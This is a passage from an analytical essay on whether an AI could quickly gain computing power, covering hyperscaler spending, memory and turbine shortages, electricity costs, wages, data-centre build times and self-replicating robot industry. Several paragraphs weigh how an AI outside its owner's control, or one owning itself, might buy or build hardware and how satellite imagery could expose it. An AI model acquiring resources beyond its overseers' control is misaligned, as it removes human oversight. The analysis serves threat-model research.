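The boom has come, led by companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's other businesses, but Alphabet said the vast majority of its share went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. About 65% of that infrastructure spending was on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres.

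Given the size of these budgets, the table's middle rows look expensive. If the four companies were the only other buyers and kept spending $730 billion a year, a newcomer would need to spend about $81 billion a year to make a tenth of the combined purchases, and $730 billion a year to make half.

Loosemore and Goertzel were less successful with two other predictions. They expected the investment needed to reach their kind of AI to keep falling as related technologies improved. Spending has instead risen enormously, but much of it pays for serving customers, so we can't infer from it what the first such AI will cost. They also thought the investment climate would quickly become irrelevant, but it still mattered in late 2026. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its third-quarter results, erasing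 $500 billion of market value. Slow growth in its search business was part of the reason. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

At the moment, then, AI does not earn enough to pay for all the computing power being bought for it, so companies are borrowing against what they expect it to earn later. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Lenders have so far been willing to fill such gaps, but an AI that depended on them to grow could stall if they stopped lending.

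Loosemore and Goertzel conceded that an AI that needed a supercomputer would spread slowly at first. They thought people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million in a couple of years. Epoch AI's estimate of at least 33 million agents makes their view look cautious, if we count today's agents as comparable to the AI they had in mind. But those agents will run on hardware whose owners already have plans for it.

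Their argument that several backers would compete to fund an AI has another problem, which is that those backers would also bid against each other for the same chips. Their money would buy more hardware only if manufacturers could supply more, and otherwise it would mostly raise the price. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Some of that is for energy and inventory, but even a newcomer with plenty of cash would find that much of the supply it wanted was already promised to other buyers.

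### Memory chips: who gave way?

AI companies compete with ordinary buyers for memory chips, which both data centres and consumer electronics need. Three manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, dominate the supply. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the prices of some chips rose tenfold in a year. SK Hynix has already sold all the DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and all the next-generation AI memory that it will make through 2029.

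Money alone no longer guarantees a place in the queue. Suppliers want binding contracts of up to five years, and customers may have to pay 25–30% in advance. The portfolio manager Carl Kawaja recalled Elon Musk telling him about an attempt to buy memory for Tesla. Musk offered Samsung a long-term commitment, and then financing guarantees for new factories, and each time Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else was offering the same. (Samsung declined to comment, and Tesla did not respond.)

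Because new factories take years to build, analysts expect DRAM capacity to grow by only 50% between 2026 and 2028. If that growth is a response to a tenfold price rise, the elasticity of supply would be about 0.18, far below the 0.5 in the illustration. This estimate is crude, because only some chips rose tenfold in price and manufacturers would have added some of the capacity anyway. Still, it suggests that for a couple of years extra money will increase the memory supply only slightly.

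Consumers have paid for part of this. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, and Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox by a third to $600. Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that phone prices have risen by 15% on average worldwide, and by more in the markets where people can least afford it. Many buyers seem to have done without. Shipments of the main processor chips for phones will be nearly 20% lower in 2026, according to *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026).

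Small companies have fared badly too. W5 Technologies, which makes communications equipment for the defence industry, ordered servers months in advance to meet a deadline. In late May its supplier said the servers were on their way, but days later said it had given them to a "more important order". Another firm took five days to approve payment for memory modules, and by then the seller had raised the price by 50%.

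So far, price competition has mostly restrained the buyers whom AI companies outbid. AI companies also pay more for each chip, and the shortage limits how fast they can all grow, but they have taken a larger share of the supply. That share can't keep rising indefinitely, because once phone and computer makers have given up all the memory they can spare, data centres can grow only as fast as the factories do.

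An AI outside its owner's control, with little money and no credit history, would begin more like one of the small buyers than like the AI companies. It could hardly sign a five-year contract and pay a quarter of the price in advance. It could try to rent from a cloud company, but it would compete with established customers for capacity that is already short. Human competition is therefore a serious obstacle for a poor AI, but a much smaller one for an AI with a rich owner or a large income.

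### Electricity bills

Unlike with memory, households have to share the cost of supplying data centres with electricity, even if they never buy a computer. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available at times of peak demand. The price depends on PJM's demand forecast, so data centres can push it up before they are built.

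PJM's capacity auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year, then reached a cap in each of the next three auctions. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. The monitor estimated how much less the auctions would have cost without data centres, and its figure includes charges for years that have not yet begun.

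The effect on household bills is harder to isolate. When the typical monthly bill from the New Jersey utility PSE&G rose by $26.87 in June 2025, the state's regulator called the PJM auction the main driver but did not estimate how much of the rise was due to data centres. Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* also gives the monitor's figures for all wholesale costs. These came to $114.50 per megawatt-hour between January and June 2026, compared with $76.16 in the same months of 2025. The monitor estimated that data centres added $11.11 to the 2026 figure. If suppliers passed all of this on, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more each month. But even if none of the $11.11 was already included in the 2025 figure, it would account for less than a third of the increase in wholesale costs.

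The effect is smaller nationally. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that existing data centres have raised wholesale power prices by 2–6%, according to *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*, an article by the energy supplier Shipley Energy published by Boston 25 News. Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price, so this would add roughly 1–3% to bills. In the grid region of the American Midwest, power companies offered 3.4% more capacity in the 2026/27 auction, and average prices fell by more than 40%. In a tight market, a small change in supply or demand can raise or lower prices sharply.

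Who pays these costs also depends on rules. According to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, the US Department of Energy has said that large electricity users, not households, must pay for the power their projects need. If regulators enforce this, an AI company will have to pay more of the cost of its own growth instead of leaving part of it to its neighbours.

### Would people still have the money to compete?

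Most people's income comes from work, so if AI drove wages down, they would have less to spend on chips, electricity and land while AI companies had more. How much people could restrain an AI by bidding against it therefore depends on what happens to wages.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepted that AI may become better than people at every task, but argued that people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. Whoever gives up least by doing a task has the comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it better. For example, an investor who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals.

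For AI, compute is the counterpart of the investor's time. In Smith's example, an AI doctor uses a certain amount of compute to produce $1,000 of value in an appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But if the same compute could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would be a waste, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor keeps the appointment.

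The example depends on compute staying expensive. If that amount of compute rents for R dollars, a hospital that uses the AI is left with 1,000 − R dollars, and one that pays a human doctor a wage of w dollars is left with 200 − w. The human doctor is the better choice only if w is below R − 800. When R is $2,000, the hospital would employ her at any wage up to $200. When R is $900, she would have to accept less than $100, and if R falls to $800, she would not be the better choice even if she worked for free.

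Smith answers that plentiful AI would make society richer, which would create more demand for AI and keep the value of its best uses high. That may keep up chip rents, but better software can still reduce the chip time a medical appointment takes. There is recent evidence for both effects. Memory became much more expensive in 2026, while Epoch AI measured a large fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance on its benchmarks. If the cost of an AI medical appointment fell in the same way, the human doctor's wage could fall even while chips remained scarce.

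Matthew Barnett made a more general case for falling wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. By AGI he meant technology that can replace human workers in every kind of labour. He started from a standard formula for the output of an economy,

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land or some other resource that nobody can make more of, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. AGI workers count as labour, so they can multiply L, and investment can multiply K too. If both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of n^(−c).

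With c = 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve wages, and technology would have to double to make up for it. Barnett thought fast technological progress might well keep wages up for many years after AGI, but he did not expect progress to continue forever, because physics limits it. In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, since workers would starve and the supply of labour would shrink. AGI workers could remove this floor if they needed less energy for the same work. Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of being below subsistence by 2045, and two in three by 2125.

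He also responded directly to the argument from comparative advantage. The argument shows that people and AI can both gain from trade, but not how much people will gain, so wages could still be too low to buy food. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 LessWrong post, makes the same point about the number of jobs and who gets the gains.

Smith's and Barnett's views are closer than they first appear. Smith's argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of compute. He acknowledged that energy is different because people need it too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners stopped using them once urban land and human effort had more profitable uses. Similarly, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith thought governments would probably prevent this. He also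 thought it might not happen even without intervention, because chip factories are so expensive that energy would not be the only limit on compute.

When Smith republished the post in 2026, he emphasised these conditions. He wrote that one could read the post as a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. On this reading, high wages depend partly on a political decision to restrict what AI companies can buy, because the market might not protect people who have little money to bid.

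But wages are only one source of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse while most people become much better off, partly because they also earn income from investments. Someone who owns shares in a chip maker or a power company gains when AI companies bid up prices and can use that gain to bid for hardware, a protection that people who live on wages alone don't have.

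Ownership also affects how much an AI can spend on hardware. The profits of a company-run AI go to its shareholders, who can decide to spend them on something other than chips. Smith's argument assumed that people would own AI like this, and he listed among his worries that AI might come to own itself. An AI that kept its own earnings could put all of them into hardware. Each successful round would leave it with more to spend, while the people bidding against it would receive none of the profit.

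## Building more chips, power and data centres with today's industry

An AI that outbids other customers gets a larger share of the hardware that manufacturers already make or plan to make. To get more than that, it needs industry to build more chips, power stations and data centres. A very capable AI could do the design and planning for these faster than people can. How much time that saves depends on how much of the work is design and planning rather than manufacturing, construction and waiting for deliveries.

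### What another gigawatt takes

Engineers often describe a large data centre by the power it draws. One gigawatt (GW) would supply about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including cooling, buildings, labour and land.

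Nvidia and its rivals design chips mostly on computers, so an AI could help with this work directly. Factories can often start making a new design without delay, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but it takes many months to produce a useful stock of the chips. Much of the chip industry's specialised knowledge passes from one researcher to another, which makes it hard for AI companies to collect as training data.

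Lithography machines print the chip's pattern onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. At the start of 2026 it had €25.5 billion of orders for them. An analyst estimated that this meant 114 machines, which ASML thought might be slightly too many, according to Dolphin Research's notes on ASML's call. The average price was therefore at least about €224 million. ASML said it could respond to higher demand in about a year or slightly longer, because it already had the cleanrooms and equipment. It also needed its customers to finish their own cleanrooms on time. Most of the orders ASML took in the last quarter of 2025 were for 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*.

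The machines go into a fab, and a new cutting-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. The lithography machines take 12–18 months of that to arrive, and the rest is spent installing them and raising the share of chips that work. A new fab takes four to five years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expected construction alone to take about three years in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add to that.

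A processor also needs memory, which was already scarce in 2026, and a packaging plant has to join the two. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can leave finished processors unused.

Building the shell of a data centre takes 18–24 months in most American markets, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Epoch AI allows another 150 days after the roof is on for fitting out the interior, installing the servers and connecting the network. The large sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power.

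Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it. Electrical Contractor, citing a 2026 report by the property company JLL, gives a national average of four years, compared with 12–18 months in 2022. An AI could probably speed up the studies of the extra load and the plans for new lines, but the utility would still have to get approvals, order equipment and build the lines and substations.

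A developer can avoid this wait by generating its own power, usually with gas turbines. But these turbines have only three global manufacturers, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). They are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery times had stretched to five years, and that the constraint was the supply chain rather than money or demand.

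Turbomachinery International (2026) reported in July that GE Vernova had firm orders for 53 GW of gas equipment and reservations for another 63 GW. The company expected its output to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Even on that schedule, it would need until about the end of 2030 to fill all these orders and reservations.

The power station costs much less than the data centre it supplies. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas plant large enough to run a one-gigawatt data centre, about 12% of the roughly $30 billion cost of the data centre itself. (The $44 billion figure is for a gigawatt of servers, not counting the power needed for cooling and other equipment.) An AI company could easily afford to pay double for turbines, but paying more wouldn't expand the manufacturers'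 factories this year.

The table gives a rough division between thinking and everything else.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Typical time | Thinking an AI might speed up | Physical work and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and several rivals | Many months from design to a stock of chips | Circuit design, simulation | Test chips, production |
| Lithography | ASML | 12–18 months for delivery | Machine design, scheduling | Making and assembling parts |
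| Fab | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 2 years to upgrade, 4–5 to build | Site plans, production settings | Permits, construction, trial production |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Years for a new factory | As for fabs | As for fabs |
| Data centre | Many builders | 1–3.6 years to reach 1 GW | Layout, purchasing plans | Construction, fitting out |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power | Up to 5 years | Turbine design, scheduling | Manufacturing, the order queue |
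| Grid connection | The local utility | About 4 years in the US | Load studies, line planning | Approvals, lines, substations |

### Longer waits for larger projects

An AI that needs only a little more hardware can avoid most of these delays. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to about $30 million of compute almost at once, and that buying up to $1 billion of processors takes around six months. An investment of $10–30 billion requires building a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, existing fabs may be unable to supply enough chips, and the wait rises to four or five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

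When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold each year. On that trend, someone would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer delays to push this back to about 2035.

Growth in the largest sites has not slowed yet. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the forecast was about a company's total compute, and the record sites all used chips from fabs that already existed. The forecast's longest delays occur only when demand exceeds what those fabs can produce.

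### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve or expand the supply chain that produces its hardware. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, as in the software-only explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can produce more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, and do all the mining and transport this requires.

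Forethought measures the possible gains in effective compute, which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra hardware.

| Loop | Main delay | Room for growth before physical limits | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 10¹² times | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | About 10⁶ times | About 65% |
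| Chip production | Years to build fabs | About 10⁵ times on Earth | About 80% |

These estimates are very rough. For software, Forethought assumed that training the first AI to match a top human expert would take 10²⁹ operations. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guessed that software might improve by a further factor of ten million. For chip technology, it expected current methods to yield about a hundredfold gain. The rest of the estimated gain would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics allows for an irreversible computing step. The energy available on Earth sets the limit on chip production, and capturing all the sun's output would raise that limit by another factor of a billion.

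Production would take a long time to reach these ceilings. A 100,000-fold increase in chip production is about 17 doublings, which would take about 50 years at three years per doubling or 17 years at one year per doubling. The more immediate question is how long each loop takes to complete.

In Forethought's analysis, a loop accelerates if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles the output, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. For chip technology, it found that each doubling of research inputs had historically produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. This is consistent with Thorstad's evidence that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If companies kept up Moore's law by putting in eighteen times the effort, their effort doubled about 4.2 times. Over the same 43 years, Moore's law would have produced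 about 21 doublings in chip capacity, or about five for each doubling of effort.

Ideas got harder to find, but the return on extra research effort was still large. An AI that could multiply that effort might therefore speed up chip progress a great deal. Forethought warns that past progress relied on physical equipment as well as thought, so extra thinking alone would achieve less. Chip researchers also have to run physical experiments, which makes their work slower to automate than software work.

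The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots and factories could build new ones twice as fast, and any improvement in their design would then make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. Both figures assume that AI has already automated the work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Fully automating chip production would require factories that run without human labour, which today's industry doesn't have.

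Forethought finds three scenarios fairly plausible. In the first, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making hardware. In the second, a software explosion fades after a gain of about a thousandfold, and further progress has to wait for chips. In the third, software and chip technology never accelerate on their own, and while industry expands, progress at first is no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024. All three scenarios eventually lead to extremely fast growth, but in two of them hardware would hold an AI back for some time.

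### If AI did all the thinking

Suppose a new fab takes three years, and design, planning and negotiation account for 40% of that time. An AI that reduced that 40% to zero would save 1.2 years, but the project would still take 1.8 years, so it would go only 1.67 times as fast. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too. If thinking takes up a fraction f of the schedule, removing it makes the project only 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

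The 40% is only an illustration, and it overstates how much an AI could shorten negotiation. An AI can prepare an offer in seconds, but a landowner or supplier may take weeks to accept it. If negotiation takes up a tenth of the schedule and the AI can't shorten it, the fab takes 2.1 years and the speed-up falls to 1.43.

Faster planning can save even less time when stages overlap. According to Epoch AI's figures, lithography machines need about two years from order to full production. A builder who ordered them immediately and had perfect plans a day later would still wait about two years for a working fab, rather than 1.8. To finish sooner, the AI would have to persuade ASML to deliver the machines earlier, perhaps by taking another customer's place in the queue.

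### Redesigning the work and building in parallel

A defender of the claim can reply that an AI would not have to use today's methods. It might design fabs that builders can assemble from standard parts, or find sources of power that don't depend on three turbine makers. It could also get more computing power out of existing fabs by improving the chips. If current methods leave room for a hundredfold gain, as Forethought estimates, this could add more computing power than building many new fabs. The AI would still need test chips to check its designs, and some of the improvements would need new machines.

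An AI could also run many projects at once. If it starts ten three-year fabs today, it gets nothing extra for three years and then gets ten fabs. This doesn't shorten the wait for the first one, but it can greatly increase the rate of growth over several rounds. Suppose each round of building takes T years and multiplies total capacity by m. The doubling time is then

T × ln 2 / ln m.

| Capacity multiplies each round by | Doubling time with 3-year rounds | Doubling time with 1.8-year rounds |
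|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

Quadrupling capacity every three years produces faster growth than doubling it every 1.8 years, so the size of each round of expansion can matter more than all the thinking time an AI could save. But ten times the fabs need ten times the lithography machines, construction workers and electricity. Most of these are contested, and the companies that make the machines would need time to expand too.

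Manufacturers currently plan much slower growth. GE Vernova intends to raise its annual turbine output by half between 2026 and 2030, which implies a doubling time of nearly seven years. Analysts expect DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half years. Data centres can grow faster than this for a while by taking a larger share of what manufacturers make.

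Growth is slow partly because manufacturers fear paying for factories that nobody needs by the time they open. An analyst quoted by EUCI said GE Vernova's decision on whether to go ahead with its expansion will depend on customers firming up future orders, and the company's chief executive said it was too early to discuss orders for 2032. An AI company might persuade manufacturers to build more if it could guarantee its purchases for many years, although AI companies were already making such offers to memory manufacturers in 2026.

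In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. Investors prefer to build in stages and see what each stage earns before they pay for the next. They might take bigger risks for an AI with a long record of accurate forecasts, but the AI would need time to build that record.

### How xAI built Colossus

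The fastest recent builds show how much time people can save without a superintelligence. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company that the job would take 24 months, and it finished in 122 days. It then doubled the site to 200,000 processors in 92 days. The company also gives a total of 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, which is 62 days more than the two stages combined.

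If the original estimate was fair, xAI worked about six times as fast as expected. For an AI to achieve that only by eliminating thinking time, thinking would have to take up 83% of the schedule. More probably, ordinary schedules contain a lot of slack that money and determination can remove, including some in the physical work. This is evidence that the 1.8 years in the fab example is not a minimum.

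But xAI had a head start. SpaceX states in its share prospectus that it put the first cluster in the shell of an existing building. Lockwood notes that the site was also close to a 1.1 GW gas power plant, and gives Nvidia's figure of 19 days between the arrival of the first rack of servers and the start of training. Nvidia and TSMC had done the slow work of designing and making the processors before the racks arrived. Colossus is therefore good evidence of how fast people can assemble a data centre, but little evidence of how fast they could build a fab.

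Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment by October 2025, 490 by April 2026 and 946 by mid-June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. In November 2025 Epoch AI had expected it to pass a gigawatt of total power in February 2026, about a year after work began. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment, so the site probably passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026, after 13 to 16 months. That was a little later than forecast, but much faster than the two to three years Epoch AI had estimated for projects costing $10–30 billion.

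The company says it brought the first Colossus 2 cluster online in 91 days, compared with about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. In Epoch AI's log, nearly eight months passed between the first land clearing and the first cluster, so the company must have started counting later or defined "online" differently.

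*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the resources that let xAI build its data centre so fast. In March 2025 xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and 100 adjacent acres. Within six months it had installed enough cooling for roughly 200 megawatts, which had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at another site. Nvidia also allocated processors to xAI.

For power, xAI bought a former Duke Energy plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators temporarily allowed it to run gas turbines without a permit. It rented many of the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. By September 2025, xAI accounted for about 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts in Solaris's order book, or 67%. Solaris had only about 425 megawatts left to offer, so another company couldn't have copied the plan with the same supplier. Other builders can also look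 for old factories, disused power stations and spare turbines, but each one they use leaves fewer for the next project.

Paying extra to get power quickly can make sense when data-centre capacity rents for so much. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to capacity at the two Colossus sites. At that rate, less than three months' rent would cover the $3.5 billion cost of a gas plant for a one-gigawatt data centre. But SpaceX had to fund the expansion before the rent came in. Its AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, so the money had to come from investors and its other businesses.

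An AI outside its owner's control would find it very hard to use this method in secret. The company had to deal with landowners, regulators, Nvidia and Solaris. Epoch AI can also estimate a site's capacity from satellite images, because the cooling equipment is too big to hide.

SpaceX has since ordered more turbines of its own. Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines* reports that the company agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile turbines and related equipment. Earlier that year it had agreed to buy another $925 million worth, with purchases running through 2029.

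## Robot factories and molecular manufacturing

However fast xAI builds, it still buys its processors from Nvidia and its turbines from manufacturers with full order books. An AI could escape this dependence if it controlled a self-replicating industry, meaning machines that together can make all the parts of further such machines without human labour. Some machines would dig ore, others would make steel, motors or chips, and others would assemble the next machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The AI would still need land, ore and energy.

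Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes how such an industry might develop and how fast it might grow. They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. AI companies have far more data on office work than on physical work, and they can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as they have trained it, whereas millions of robots would take years to make.

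### Three stages

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them and coordinate whole building sites. Forethought estimates that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and that better organisation would triple the output of firms. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers lose their jobs and move into manual work. Multiplying these gains and rounding down gives about ten times today's physical output.

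The threefold gain from organisation, which comes from comparing the best firms with the average, looks high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used more cautious figures in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder expected AI to remove only about a third of such differences, because the rest reflect things like location, pricing and measurement errors. On those figures, the average plant would produce roughly a sixth more.

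This gain, whatever its size, happens only once, because factories can't make more human workers. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Many would be humanoid at first, since most equipment suits human bodies, and more specialised machines would follow. Factories could then produce their own workforce, so their growth would compound.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of products. Small things are generally quicker to build; bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than larger organisms. The most precise version is molecular manufacturing, which would assemble atoms or molecules according to a design. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous, but nobody has built the factories he proposed. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) that Drexler first described tiny self-reproducing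 factories that could wander about like bacteria, and later favoured general-purpose factories the size of a refrigerator.

### How long would the first doubling take?

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought made two estimates of how long a doubling would take once AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, assuming physical technology did not otherwise improve.

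The first estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories would take 5.4/2.6 = 2.1 years to produce as much capital as they use. If they reinvested their output continuously, the new capital would produce more capital, and the doubling time would fall to about 1.4 years. According to Forethought, control by superhuman AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

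This method leaves out the power stations, mines and railways that supply the factories. A self-replicating industry would have to reproduce these too, and many of them need more capital per dollar of output than a factory does.

The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the most productive people could do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is based on the robot's makers using an existing factory and recovering the factory's cost over many years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would have to recover the cost of new factories in about one year, and building factories faster would also cost more. After allowing for these added costs, and for savings on engineers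 and managers, Forethought again arrived at about a year or less.

Even after a robot has earned its purchase price, another can be built only if someone has spare capacity to make it. The $240,000 figure also depends on human labour being scarce. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, for the same reason that Barnett expected human wages to fall. Both estimates are therefore very loose, and the note's appendix ends with the wider range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

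### From a year to a week

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Forethought thinks robot costs will probably halve with every one to five doublings. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same industry can make robots twice as fast.

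Suppose there are 100,000 humanoid robots at the start, slightly more than anyone had built by 2025, and the first doubling takes a year. The table shows when the doubling time would fall below a week. It uses Binder's figure of one kilowatt of power per robot.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double in under a week | Number of robots by then | Power they would use |
|---|---|---|---|
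| 1 | 2.0 years | 6.4 million | 6.4 GW |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 26 billion | 26,000 GW |
| 5 | 9.8 years | 107 trillion | 107 million GW |

In the middle case, the robots alone would need more than the roughly 18,000 GW of power that the world currently uses from all sources. In the slowest case, they would need over half the sunlight that reaches Earth. Forethought's own calculation allows more robots because Forethought assumes that each uses only 100 watts, like a human body. It concludes that robots could reach doubling times of days or less before they ran out of energy.

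Lower costs may not shorten construction by the same amount, though. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simple model of an industry that produces κ units of new capital a year for each unit it has. If new capital takes τ years to become useful, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = κe^(−λτ).

With κ = 0.7, a delay of three months raises the doubling time from one year to nearly 14 months. With κ = 44, the industry would double in less than six days without a delay, but in about five weeks with the same three-month delay. Robots could double every few days only if whole factories, including their power supply, took days to build.

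### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

Binder's main calculation includes the mines and power stations that Forethought's first estimate omits. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Related tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 2017 tables, which divide the economy into about 400 industries.

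Each industry's output has to cover three uses: the goods that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the goods it uses up, D the equipment it must replace each year, and K the equipment it needs to have. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that every industry can sustain together.

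If there were only one industry, g would be its net output divided by its capital. If net output were 70% of the capital stock a year and all of it were continuously reinvested, the stock would double in ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year. Binder's results for the full economy are close to this. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds a cost or delay to the row above.

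| | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and compute cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Ore and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| Transport and construction take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

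The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- AI and robots can do all the work in the industries that make and supply capital goods.
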